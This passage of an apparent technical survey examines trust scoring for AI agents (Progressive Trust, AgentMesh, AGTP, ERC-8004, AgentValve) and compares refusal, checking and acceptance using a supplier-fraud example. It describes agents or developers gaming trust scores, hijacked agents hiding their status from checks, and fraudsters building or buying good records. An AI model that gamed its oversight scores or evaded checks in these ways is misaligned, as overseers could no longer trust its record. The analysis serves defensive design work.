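Other early systems drew on more than one observer. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, gave each member of a file-sharing network a single trust value based on its upload history. In 2003 simulations, this significantly reduced the number of fake files. *FIRE*, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), assessed a peer using an agent's own dealings with it, the peer's role, witness reports and third-party references. FIRE can also rate how credible the reporters are, according to *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*.

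### Progressive Trust: five scores from a signed log

Progressive Trust takes its evidence from a log that the operator's enforcement software signs and the agent can't edit. The table shows what moves an agent's score on each of the five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.30 | High declared confidence in an action that policy permits | High declared confidence in an action that policy forbids |
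| Judgment | 0.25 | Asking a person for help, above all when the person then stops the action | Asking about trivial matters, or repeatedly declaring doubts without asking |
| Effectiveness | 0.20 | Reaching the goal of a session | Breaking policy or having authority revoked |
| Precision | 0.15 | Rarely having to undo its own actions | Undoing them often |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | Changing approach after a refusal, and succeeding | Repeating the refused action |

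Some of the draft's rules need work. It defines precision as 1 − (share of actions undone)/0.05, with a minimum of zero. In its worked example, an agent that undoes one action in 47 scores 0.90, but the formula gives 0.57.

The judgment rules can also lower an agent's score for good judgment. Sato counts it as strongly negative when an agent asks for help it needs and nobody answers in time, but only mildly negative when an agent declares doubts and doesn't ask. An agent whose overseer is often away would therefore score better by not asking for help.

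More seriously, none of the dimensions directly measures whether the agent's output is true. If the supplier's agent sends a false account notice that policy permits and nobody undoes it, no score falls, and the agent's self-assessment score rises if it was confident.

The weights produce a composite score for people to read, and the draft forbids automated changes of authority based on that score alone. The draft allows a recommendation that a person grant more authority only if each dimension meets its own threshold over at least 20 sessions, with no declining trend and no serious failure in the past 30 days.

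The ban is less firm for reductions in authority. A composite that has decayed far enough can trigger a recommendation to cut an agent's authority, and operators may have the system apply the least urgent cuts automatically. The composite alone could then determine a cut, though a mistaken cut is at least safer than a mistaken increase.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent couldn't use these scores, because the draft covers only agents under a single operator and forbids giving other agents access to the records. Sato leaves sharing between operators to a separate draft.

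### AgentMesh: a running average

Microsoft's AgentMesh also uses five dimensions: policy compliance (weighted 0.25), security posture (0.25), output quality (0.20), resource efficiency (0.15) and collaboration health (0.15).

Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for developers, explains where the numbers come from. Output quality depends on whether the recipients of an agent's work accept it, for example, and collaboration health on how often its handshakes with other agents succeed. Each new signal moves a dimension a tenth of the way towards the signal's value:

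new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × signal

AgentMesh counts a completed task as a perfect signal for both output quality and policy compliance. A failed task lowers only the quality score, which is reasonable because the agent may have followed every rule and still failed. But an agent can also succeed by breaking a rule that nobody checked, and AgentMesh would then raise its compliance score.

### AGTP: scores from competing issuers

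Hood models AGTP's trust scores on credit ratings. Several issuers could rate the same agent, each with its own formula, and a receiving agent would choose which issuers to trust. A compromised issuer could give any agent any score, so Hood suggests consulting more than one issuer.

The draft lists five dimensions: provenance (how well the agent's identity is established), attestation, behavioural history, reputation among peers, and compliance with policy. It calls this list a placeholder and doesn't yet define how to measure reputation among peers.

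Hood warns that a score is "reflexive" if it mainly reflects compliance with the issuer's own policies. From such a score, a receiving agent can learn whether the issuer trusts the peer, but not whether the peer behaves well. The warning applies to much of AgentMesh and Progressive Trust. A quarter of AgentMesh's weight goes to policy compliance, and the most heavily weighted dimension in Progressive Trust depends on what the operator's own policy permits. Hood recommends prioritizing observable evidence, such as how often an agent oversteps its permissions.

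### Averages and gates

Neither Microsoft document prints the formula for AgentMesh's total score. The specification describes scores as "computed from five weighted dimensions", and the tutorial shows each dimension's "contribution" to the total, so the likeliest formula is a plain weighted sum:

score = 1,000 × (0.25*P* + 0.25*S* + 0.20*Q* + 0.15*R* + 0.15*C*)

Here *P* is policy compliance, *S* security posture, *Q* output quality, *R* resource efficiency and *C* collaboration health, each from 0 to 1. The default threshold for trusting a peer is 700, so an agent with zero for security and full marks elsewhere passes with 750. An agent whose every output is rejected could also pass, with a score of 800.

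The running average also makes the score fall slowly. If an agent with a perfect score commits ten security violations in a row, its security value drops to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and its total to about 837.

Microsoft also has a separate monitor that quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after 20 failed calls in a row, 10 attempts to use capabilities it lacks, or more than 100 calls in a minute. This would stop a runaway program, but probably not an agent that sends one fraudulent account notice a day. The monitor doesn't change the trust score unless a developer connects the two.

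Hood advises issuers against linear averages because they let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Some dimensions, such as provenance and attestation, should act as gates, so that a low score on one of them dominates the total. OpenAgenet's rule that every check must pass is the strictest version of this idea.

Hood doesn't prescribe a formula, but one option is to multiply the dimensions instead of adding them:

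score = 1,000 × *P*^0.25 × *S*^0.25 × *Q*^0.20 × *R*^0.15 × *C*^0.15

A security value of zero now makes the total zero. If security is 0.2 and every other value is at its maximum, the total is 669, just below the threshold, whereas the weighted sum gives 800.

Gates also carry risks, because one low dimension can ruin the whole score. A faulty sensor can shut out an honest agent, and a competitor knows which dimension to attack with false reports. Gates are therefore better suited to evidence that is hard to fake, such as attestation, and averaging to noisier evidence, such as customer feedback. If the issuer publishes the separate dimensions, as Hood recommends, a receiving agent can also apply its own gates.

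### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. The standard offers the best evidence so far of how open reputation systems work in practice.

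For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, from the system's launch there in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They also fetched the files linked in the records and examined payments and transaction fees. To look for fake reviewers, they traced which account first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups of reviewers with the same funder.

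| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
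| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had both a valid registration file and a declared service, and on Ethereum 53% had never linked to a file. Registration counts, such as the more than 550,000 that *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports for blockchain-based agent markets, therefore don't show how many agents are working.

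At least 98.7% of the feedback records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have used the agents without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent any payment of the type normally needed to buy an agent's services.

Reviewers also used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an average of the values is meaningless. The standard allows this mix and leaves other software to interpret the values.

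Even with a common scale, the registry's built-in average is easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker can move the mean to any target *τ* with a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. The contract would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that mean down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach a mean of 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70.

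The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Two strangers who bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange could look like one person with two accounts, and a legitimate rating service might run many accounts. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The findings on missing evidence and low cost don't depend on this test.

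The study didn't establish that anyone lost money because of a manipulated score. The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's feedback and relies on callers to select reviewers they trust, but the systems meant to rate the reviewers didn't exist yet.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, among other changes. A median is reliable only when honest reviewers supply most of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers supplied more than 90% of them, so if the flags are even roughly right, they would control the median too. A receiving agent should therefore give almost no weight to an open registry's score unless it can discard feedback without proof of a real transaction.

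### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence. ERC-8004 prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new account. Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder. This would catch careless attackers, but others could avoid the limit by funding each account through a different route.

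AgentValve limits the damage fake agents can do instead of trying to identify them. Each link in its network limits how much money one agent may risk on another. A payment can go ahead only if chains of links from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity, which the system reserves until the buyer reports back. Positive or neutral feedback frees the capacity, while negative feedback uses it up permanently.

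Suppose honest agents have two links to a fraudster's group, each with a limit of 10. The fraudster can create thousands of identities and link them to one another with limits of 1,000, but every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of the two original links. The honest agents therefore can never have more than 20 at risk. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this bound held against up to 10,000 fake identities, as they prove it must, and approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21.

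Someone has to choose a set of honest agents for the system to start from. Attackers can also pose as buyers and leave bad feedback to use up honest agents' capacity. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by making the attackers pay. For instance, if a chain can have at most four links, each dollar the attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between those agents.

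### Collusion

Real customers can also conspire to raise each other's ratings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly because they had rated each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to feedback from agents with good reputations. This helps against lone liars, but colluders can raise one another's reputations so that their false feedback counts for more. The method therefore needs some independent reason to believe at least a few of the reviewers.

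Requiring proof of payment, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, would make casual fraud harder. But someone who owns both agents would be paying themselves and would lose only the transaction fee. AgentValve handles this case better because payments within a fraudster's group don't increase what honest agents can lose to that group.

### Building a record in order to betray it

The eBay sellers had also made honest sales before the attempted fraud. An agent could do the same by completing 99 honest sales of €20 each and then stealing €40,000. Under the beta formula, the theft would lower its score from 100/101, or 0.99, to 100/102, or 0.98.

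Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If every €1,000 counts as one dealing, the 99 sales count as only 1.98 successes, and the agent scores 0.75 before the theft and 0.07 after it. This protects later victims well, but the first victim sees only the score of 0.75. The weighting also gives colluders a reason to send each other large sums.

AgentMesh's scores look especially easy to build up. A new agent starts with 500 points, which suggests half marks on every dimension. If the total is a weighted sum and no decay sets in, 21 completed tasks would take the agent past 700, even without any evidence about its security:

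500 + 1,000 × 0.45 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²¹) ≈ 700

The 0.45 is the combined weight of policy compliance and output quality. The tasks could all be trivial, since the formula ignores their difficulty. Sato gives more weight to long sessions when scoring effectiveness and recommends separate records for different kinds of work. With separate records, a good history of changing delivery dates wouldn't make an agent more trusted with bank details, but honest agents would also need longer to earn trust.

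An attacker may be able to buy a good record instead of earning one. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and feedback stays with the identity, so a buyer acquires the seller's reputation. Ignoring feedback from before the latest transfer would help, but an owner could still hand over the account that holds the token, and no token transfer would be recorded.

Limiting the amount at risk protects even the first victim, whatever the peer's score. AgentValve would block a €40,000 payment to a seller whose buyers' links could support only €500. But successful payments can add capacity, so a patient fraudster could probably raise the limit by making honest sales first.

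### The newcomer with no record

An honest newcomer looks just like a fraudster who has abandoned a name with a bad record. Under the beta formula, an agent with three failures and no successes scores 0.2. If its owner registers it again under a new name, it returns to the starting score of 0.5. Any agent scoring below that can gain in this way.

A low starting score reduces the temptation but makes it harder for honest newcomers to get work. Hood recommends starting between 0.40 and 0.60. AgentMesh starts new agents at 500, well below its default threshold of 700, and a handshake fails for this reason in an example in Microsoft's specification. If every peer kept that threshold, a new agent would have trouble getting the tasks it needs to raise its score.

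AgentMesh's agent cards create the opposite risk because the score on a card defaults to 1.0, the maximum. A receiving agent that read the card instead of the registry would treat a stranger as fully trustworthy. The specification therefore requires agents to use the registry's score.

AgentValve charges newcomers a fee for their first link from one of its trusted starting agents. This makes starting over more expensive, but honest newcomers have to pay too, and someone planning to steal €40,000 can afford a much higher fee than someone hoping to sell translations for €5.

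A receiving agent can also give a newcomer harmless work first and check the results itself. The purchasing agent might ask an unknown supplier's agent for delivery estimates and compare them with the actual arrival dates. This gives it first-hand evidence that fake reviewers can't alter, but the test takes time and does little to predict how the supplier's agent will behave when €40,000 is at stake.

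## Trust levels: matching what a peer may do to the evidence

An unknown supplier's agent that gives accurate delivery estimates has earned some trust, but not enough to change the bank account for a €40,000 payment. If the purchasing agent could only trust a peer completely or not at all, it would have to either ignore the estimates or accept the new bank details. Trust levels avoid this choice by sorting peers into a few ranked classes, each with its own set of permitted actions.

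### When to refuse, check or accept

A small model helps to show where the lines between levels should go. Let *p* be the chance that the peer is sound, so that acting on its request turns out well. Acting brings a gain *G* if the peer is sound and a loss *L* if it isn't. The receiving agent can also pay *c* for a check that always gives the right answer. Its three options have these expected values:

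- **Refuse:** 0
- **Accept:** *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- **Check, and act only if the peer is sound:** *pG* − *c*

Checking is better than refusing when *p* is above *c*/*G*. Accepting is better than checking when the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than *c*, which means *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *G* = 10, *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, the receiving agent should refuse if *p* is below 0.1, check if it is between 0.1 and 0.99, and accept if it is above 0.99. For a peer with *p* = 0.5, accepting the request would lose 45 on average, refusing would gain nothing, and checking would gain 4 on average.

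The table shows how the boundaries change with the stakes. The last two rows use invented but plausible figures for the purchasing agent: a €200 late fee if it ignores a real change of bank, a small saving from an updated delivery date, and €10 of staff time for a phone call.

| Case | *G* | *L* | *c* | Refuse below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
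| Ten times the loss | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| A tenth of the loss | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Check costs five times as much | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Check costs ten times as much | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| New bank account | €200 | €40,000 | €10 | 0.05 | 0.99975 |
| New delivery date | €5 | €20 | €10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As long as checking is worthwhile, a larger loss raises only the upper boundary, and a larger gain lowers only the lower one. If the check costs more than *GL*/(*G* + *L*), it is never worth making, and a single boundary remains at *L*/(*G* + *L*). This happens with the delivery date, where a €10 phone call costs more than it could save.

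A peer with *p* = 0.95 can therefore change a delivery date without confirmation, but switching to a new bank account requires a phone call. Skipping the call would be justified only if the chance of a bad outcome were below 1 in 4,000.

### Imperfect checks and uncertain estimates

Real checks miss things. If a share *e* of unsound peers pass the check, and all sound ones do, the lower boundary rises to

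(*c* + *eL*) / (*G* + *eL*)

In the starting case, a check that misses one in ten unsound peers is worth using only if *p* is above 0.55, instead of 0.1. Llama Guard 3, which caught 54% of unsafe examples in tests by Jin and colleagues, would be worth using only if *p* were above 0.84, even if it never raised a false alarm. Below these thresholds, the receiving agent does better to refuse outright.

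A second check with the same 10% miss rate would lower the boundary from 0.55 to 0.27, even at twice the cost, provided the two checks fail independently. They probably don't if both rely on the peer's own server.

The other weak point is *p*. Under Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula, a peer needs 99 successes without a failure before its estimate rises above 0.99. It needs nearly 4,000 to pass the boundary for the bank account, and few suppliers send that many messages to one customer.

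The request also changes *p*. Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from a hijacked agent, and that hijacked agents announce a new bank account in half of their messages while sound agents do so in one of every 1,000. Out of a million messages, sound agents then send 999 such announcements and hijacked agents send 500. The chance that the sender is sound is 0.999 for an average message but only 0.67 for one announcing a new account. A score for the peer can't capture this difference, so the receiving agent has to look at what the peer is asking for.

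### AgentMesh's handshake

AgentMesh puts the decision at the end of its handshake. If the purchasing agent has no recent result to reuse, it sends a random challenge and looks the peer up in a shared registry. The peer signs its reply, and the purchasing agent then runs eight checks in a fixed order:

1. The reply answers this challenge.
2. The challenge is still valid.
3. The reply comes from the expected agent, if the caller named one.
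4. The registry lists the agent as active.
5. The signature is valid under the key in the registry.
6. The key in the reply matches the one in the registry.
7. The agent's trust score in the registry meets the caller's minimum.
8. The registry lists every capability the caller requires.

The handshake stops at the first failure. In an example from Microsoft, a registered peer signs correctly and passes every identity check, but the caller rejects it with the reason "Trust score 500 below required 700". The peer's reply also has a field for its own score, which the caller must ignore when deciding on access.

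The score also determines the peer's level:

| Level | Score | Default communication |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900 to 1,000 | Full |
| Trusted | 700 to 899 | Full |
| Standard | 500 to 699 | Restricted |
| Probationary | 300 to 499 | Denied |
| Untrusted | 0 to 299 | Denied |

The default settings produce fewer than five kinds of treatment. The top two levels get the same communication rights. The specification doesn't define "restricted", and its rules for creating tasks and calling tools reject any peer below the caller's minimum, which is 700 by default.

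A trust level doesn't replace specific permissions. In another of Microsoft's examples, a peer with a score of 800 asks to run a database query. The peer passes the trust check, but the tool rejects the request because the peer has permission only to read data.

A score of 700 isn't a probability, and neither specification connects scores to how often agents prove reliable. If 700 did mean a 70% chance that the peer was sound, accepting the peer in the starting case above would lose 23 on average. A caller can set a different minimum for each handshake, so a manufacturer could require 900 for payments and 500 for delivery dates, but it would still have to find out how often agents with those scores are reliable.

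### Proof of identity and good conduct

AgentMesh's "standard" trust level begins at 500 points, but the same label in a handshake result begins at 400. Microsoft calls the difference intentional, because a peer in a handshake "has already passed cryptographic verification". This treats proof of identity as a substitute for good conduct, but passing verification doesn't make a peer with 450 points behave any better.

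Hood's AGTP draft gives each agent a tier, which reflects how strongly it proved its identity at registration, and a separate trust score from 0 to 1 for its behaviour. Tier 1 agents have proved control of a web domain, appeared in a public log, or proved control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Tier 2 agents only claim to belong to an organisation. Tier 3 agents are for experiments, and operators may not use them in production.

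A combined rating might place a Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.30 close to a Tier 2 agent with a score of 0.85, although they call for different responses. The manufacturer knows who the Tier 1 agent is but has reason to expect bad work, which a stronger signature wouldn't improve. The Tier 2 agent has a good record but may not belong to the company it names, and more good conduct wouldn't settle whether it does.

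The tier also limits what an agent may do. Only Tier 1 agents are eligible for financial transactions, and Tier 2 agents without an additional certificate may do little more than look up documents and information. The purchasing agent should therefore require Tier 1 and a good score before it considers a new bank account.

The separation isn't complete, because the draft also counts provenance towards the trust score, so identity can count twice. A receiving agent interested only in conduct should read the separate figure for behavioural history, if the issuer publishes it. It should also check the proof behind a tier, because under the draft a server reports the tier given in an agent's identity document even if the original registration record has a different one.

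### Other ways to reach a decision

A fixed threshold is easy to program, explain and audit. Its main weakness is that it uses only the peer's score and leaves out the stakes, which are also an input to the model above.

AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers the action from three sides. It judges the authority the agent has received, its owner's rules of behaviour (the "constitution"), and the rules of the site where the action would take place. According to MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, it ranks the possible judgments Deny < Review < Permit and combines them conservatively, so the strictest one wins:

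decision = min(authority, owner's rules, site's rules)

Suppose the purchasing agent has authority to pay invoices, and the payment system accepts the transaction, but the manufacturer's own rules require a review of every new account. The result is Review. Of the 27 possible combinations, one results in Permit, seven in Review and 19 in Deny. These outcomes correspond to accepting, checking and refusing in the model, but AgentBound uses rules instead of an estimate of *p*, which helps when nobody has a good estimate. However, the result is only as sensible as the rules, and a cautious rule in any of the three places can block useful work.

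MacGuire's own system, xChk, is an identity service that collects different kinds of proof about a person, such as a government ID check, a company login or a registered passkey, and passes on those the person chooses to share. It lets each recipient decide which combination is sufficient instead of reducing the proofs to one level. A bank could insist on an ID check and a passkey, for example, while a discussion forum could accept a company login. xChk also has an optional overall score, but it is only advisory.

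For AI agents, xChk answers each request with "allow", "attest" or "forbid". "Attest" means a person must approve the action with a passkey, and the approval covers only that action for about 15 minutes. The service is running, but MacGuire documents only one outside website that uses its login and reports no timings for successful agent requests. The approach suits the purchasing agent because the manufacturer bears the loss and knows the stakes better than any identity service. But every recipient has to write a sensible policy, and a small company may accept whatever the supplier sends.

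*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft also known as the Autonomy Governor, describes a system that estimates the risk of an action before an agent takes it. The system derives a required level of assurance from that risk and lets the action proceed only if the agent meets it. For ordinary tasks, the levels range from acting alone, through preparing a draft for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. The system records the risk, the requirement and whether the agent met it.

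This comes closest to the model, since the required evidence rises with the stakes. However, Zagarella leaves open the hard parts, which are how to calculate the risk and how to turn it into a level. An attacker who can make a risky action look safe can lower the evidence requirement without triggering a refusal. If the purchasing agent classed the message about the new account as a routine update to contact details, the rest of the system would let it through even if it worked correctly.

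### Raising and lowering authority

Under Sato's Progressive Trust draft, only a person can raise an agent's authority, and operators may not switch this rule off. Software may lower authority by itself in some cases. The model supports treating the two directions differently, because wrongly raising authority can do much more harm than wrongly lowering it. In the starting case, wrongly moving a peer with *p* = 0.5 from "check" to "accept" turns an average gain of 4 into an average loss of 45, while wrongly moving a peer with *p* = 0.995 from "accept" to "check" lowers the average gain by only 0.5.

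Human approval also reduces the incentive to manipulate a score, because a high score leads only to a recommendation. The value of human approval depends on whether the person examines the evidence or just clicks "approve".

The draft is inconsistent about when an agent's authority can be cut automatically. Its introduction allows this in response to strongly negative behaviour, but the detailed rules allow it only at the lowest of three levels of urgency. An agent that has just committed a serious violation could therefore keep its authority until somebody answers the alert, while one whose score has slipped a little could lose some at once. A possible reason for waiting is that a cut also revokes permissions the agent has passed on to others, so a false alarm could stop many agents. Temporarily suspending the agent would deal with both problems better than waiting.

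An agent's authority can also grow without anyone approving the change, because Sato lets access rules refer directly to the agent's scores. In one example, an agent may read health details in a booking once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgment score reaches 0.70, provided a person has already given it general permission for that kind of data.

Zagarella proposes a similar asymmetry for assurance. One failed check immediately raises the requirement by a level, and the requirement falls again only after the pass rate has stayed high for several rounds. A second rule in the draft raises the requirement when the pass rate drops below a lower limit, and the two rules can conflict. One failure in 50 checks raises the requirement under the first rule, but the pass rate is still 98%, which could be high enough to count towards relaxing it.

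AgentMesh's quarantine, by contrast, ends automatically after 15 minutes, and the release resets the agent's counts of consecutive failures and refused requests to zero. The agent regains its access without anyone having looked at what went wrong.

### When the peer's state is unknown

A receiving agent often can't complete a check because a server is down or the peer has never published its status. It can then go ahead (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). *Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026) recommends failing open when a health page doesn't answer. AgentMesh's design principles require every enforcement check to deny access when it fails.

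A caller has reason to go ahead when a peer provides no health information, because the cause is usually innocent. Hardly any agents publish a health page yet, so a caller that required one would have almost no peers to deal with. Refusing would also give attackers an easy way to stop business, since they would only have to take down the status server.

The case for refusing is that a bad peer can choose to be silent. A hijacked agent that would get a poor report can block the page so that callers treat it as unknown, and attackers will do this if callers treat unknown peers better than peers with poor reports. Refusing can also add little work. If 1% of checks fail and the purchasing agent receives 200 requests a day, it has to pass two a day to a person.

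Liang's advice and AgentMesh's rule conflict less than they seem to, because the advice is about operational health and the rule covers identity and authority. A peer with a slow server is mostly a nuisance, but a peer with no valid authority can leave the manufacturer with a payment that nobody will take responsibility for. In the model, an unknown state leaves the receiving agent with the average *p* for peers that fail to answer, not a *p* of zero. That average may be high enough to accept a delivery date from the peer, but certainly not to accept bank account details.

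AgentMesh doesn't always follow its own principle. If it can't look up a trust score, it uses the default of 500, according to Microsoft's table of how operations "fail closed". In the same specification, Microsoft suggests generally permitting actions at scores of 500 or above. An agent with a score of 250 could therefore gain access if the lookup fails.

A receiving agent can also give a peer with missing evidence fewer rights instead of none. Hood does this for identity. If a receiving agent can't reach the service that confirms a registration key, it treats the peer as lower-tier. Similarly, if the purchasing agent can't reach a status server, it could keep accepting delivery dates but hold anything involving money.

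### Objections to levels

Scores can look more exact than they are. Hood requires at least two decimal places, however little evidence an issuer has. If an agent succeeds in 18 of its first 20 sessions, the beta formula gives 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the data don't clearly show whether the agent is above or below a threshold of 0.80. Levels partly address this problem because five classes imply less precision than 1,001 possible scores. Sato's draft goes further by marking a score as low-confidence until it rests on at least 20 sessions, though the example shows that a score based on 20 sessions can still be uncertain.

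Trust levels also create sharp cutoffs. An AgentMesh peer gets full communication at 700 points but not at 699. At the default rate of decay, a peer with 701 points falls below 700 within an hour if it receives no positive signals, and one positive signal, worth five points, brings it back above. Zagarella's remedy is to use separate limits for moving up and down. A peer might lose "trusted" status below 680 and regain it only after staying above 720 for some time. This stops small changes in score from repeatedly changing a peer's level, but two peers with 700 points may be treated differently because of their histories, and an honest peer needs longer to recover from a false alarm.

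A sharp cutoff does little harm if it is in the right place and the next level down is a check. At *p* = 0.99 in the starting case, accepting and checking are both worth 8.9, so a small error on either side loses very little value. The loss is much larger if the next level down is refusal, as in AgentMesh's handshake, because a peer just below the cutoff would lose nearly the whole value of the deal.

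Agents, or the developers who tune them, may also aim at the score instead of the conduct it is meant to measure. Sato anticipates some of this. An agent might try to raise its judgment score by asking for help with trivial matters, so a question that a person approves in under 30 seconds counts slightly against it. But an agent could get around this by writing a longer question, and any fixed rule invites similar workarounds. Unannounced spot checks of the work itself are harder to prepare for, and requiring confirmation for every large payment limits what an agent can gain from an inflated score.

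The most serious objection to trust levels is that agents at the top may go unwatched. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has four levels for a company's own agents. An Intern only observes and reports, a Junior acts after human approval, and a Senior acts and then notifies people. A Principal works on its own within its domain, with "strategic oversight only". An agent can reach the top level in as little as 14 weeks if it passes reviews of its performance, security, business value and incident record and gets the necessary signatures.

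Good behaviour under close supervision is weak evidence of good behaviour without it. The waiting periods are also short for detecting rare failures. If an agent handles 80 bank account changes in its eight weeks as a Senior without a critical incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be almost 4%, at the 95% confidence level. Less supervision after promotion then makes the next failure harder to notice, which matters because the framework relies on automatic demotion after a significant incident.

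The Cloud Security Alliance could reply that Principals remain under continuous monitoring, with real-time scoring of unusual behaviour and complete records. In its only practical example, which is well below Principal level, an unnamed healthcare IT team promoted an agent from Intern to Junior, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. That rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the recommendations were right, and the framework itself lists approval fatigue as a risk at this level. A safer framework would reduce supervision of routine work but keep a human check on rare, expensive actions at every level.

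### Deciding the payment request

Suppose the supplier's agent has proved its identity and has a good score. It asks the purchasing agent to pay the €40,000 invoice into a new account, and it also asks to move a delivery by two days.

If the other agent is healthy and under no restriction, the purchasing agent should accept the new delivery date. The estimate of 0.67 for the bank account is well within the range that calls for checking, 0.05 to 0.99975, so a person should phone the supplier on the number already on file. The purchasing agent should pay only if the supplier confirms the account and a status check just before payment shows no suspension.

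If the agent is degraded and a fifth of its requests are failing, its messages are more likely to be garbled. If that lowers *p* for the delivery date to 0.75, below the boundary of 0.80, the purchasing agent should keep the old date and ask again later. The employee should still phone the supplier about the account, but should have the supplier read out the full account number instead of just confirming that it has changed banks.

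If the supplier has quarantined the agent, the purchasing agent should refuse both requests, whatever the score. Someone should still phone the supplier to report the message and ask whether the company itself wants to change its account. If it does, the manufacturer can act on that as a new instruction from the supplier's staff. The manufacturer shouldn't revive the agent's request merely because a 15-minute quarantine has ended.

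## Vouching and delegation: trusting a peer through third parties

Even the phone call to the supplier requires the manufacturer to trust whoever put the number on file. Nearly every other check on a peer also relies on a third party. A certificate depends on the authority that signed it, a suspension notice on the supplier's status server, an attestation on the chip maker, and a trust score on whoever calculated it. These parties all vouch for the peer, so the receiving agent has to decide which of them to believe as well as how far to trust the peer.

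### Who can vouch

The simplest arrangement is a single registry. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes one for agents that create other agents. A certificate authority signs templates that state what each kind of agent may do, and other programs accept an agent only if its certificate traces back to that authority.

A receiving agent can instead keep its own list of accepted issuers. Under Hood's AGTP draft, the list can contain the issuers' keys or the web addresses to fetch them from, and one matching entry is enough. The draft also describes competing scorers, modeled on credit bureaus, that vouch for an agent's conduct.

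*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts, a signed file in which companies, industry groups or certification bodies vouch for an agent's abilities. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system in which agents certify one another, forming a web of trust without a central body.

| Arrangement | Who admits a peer | Who can expel it | What a dishonest or hacked voucher can do | If the voucher is offline |
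|---|---|---|---|---|
| One registry | The registry's authority | The same authority | Certify any agent; after a break-in, everyone needs new certificates | All checks that need it fail closed |
| Accepted issuers | Any issuer on the list | The receiving agent, by dropping the issuer and all its agents | Admit any agent until the receiving agent drops it | Stored keys still work; if a key is unavailable, the peer gets a lower tier |
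| Competing scorers | Nobody; they only rate | Nobody, though a scorer can give a 0 | Give any agent any score | Scores go stale, after 30 seconds for payments |
| AgentFacts | Any issuer the client accepts | The issuer, by revoking its credential | Sign false claims, which other groups may accept too | Stored files work until they expire |
| PANDA | Any member | Nobody, unless the peer stops responding | Bring in any number of agents | Other members have copies of its certificates |

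### Registries and lists of issuers

A registry can certify an agent without evidence that it works well. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) points out that registries from Amazon, Microsoft and the open-source project MLflow let operators publish an agent by manual approval, without requiring an evaluation. A published agent can also stay listed indefinitely without being retested, even if its model has changed, and old versions can stay listed after new ones replace them. A listing may still look like a recommendation because, under the definition in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a registry also holds trust metadata and audit logs.

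Accepting more issuers protects the receiving agent against outages but exposes it to more break-ins. If the purchasing agent accepts five issuers, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in during the year, the chance that attackers get into at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If it requires certificates from two of the five, attackers need to break into at least two, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. But honest peers then need two certificates too, and an outage at one issuer can block them.

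### Competing credit bureaus

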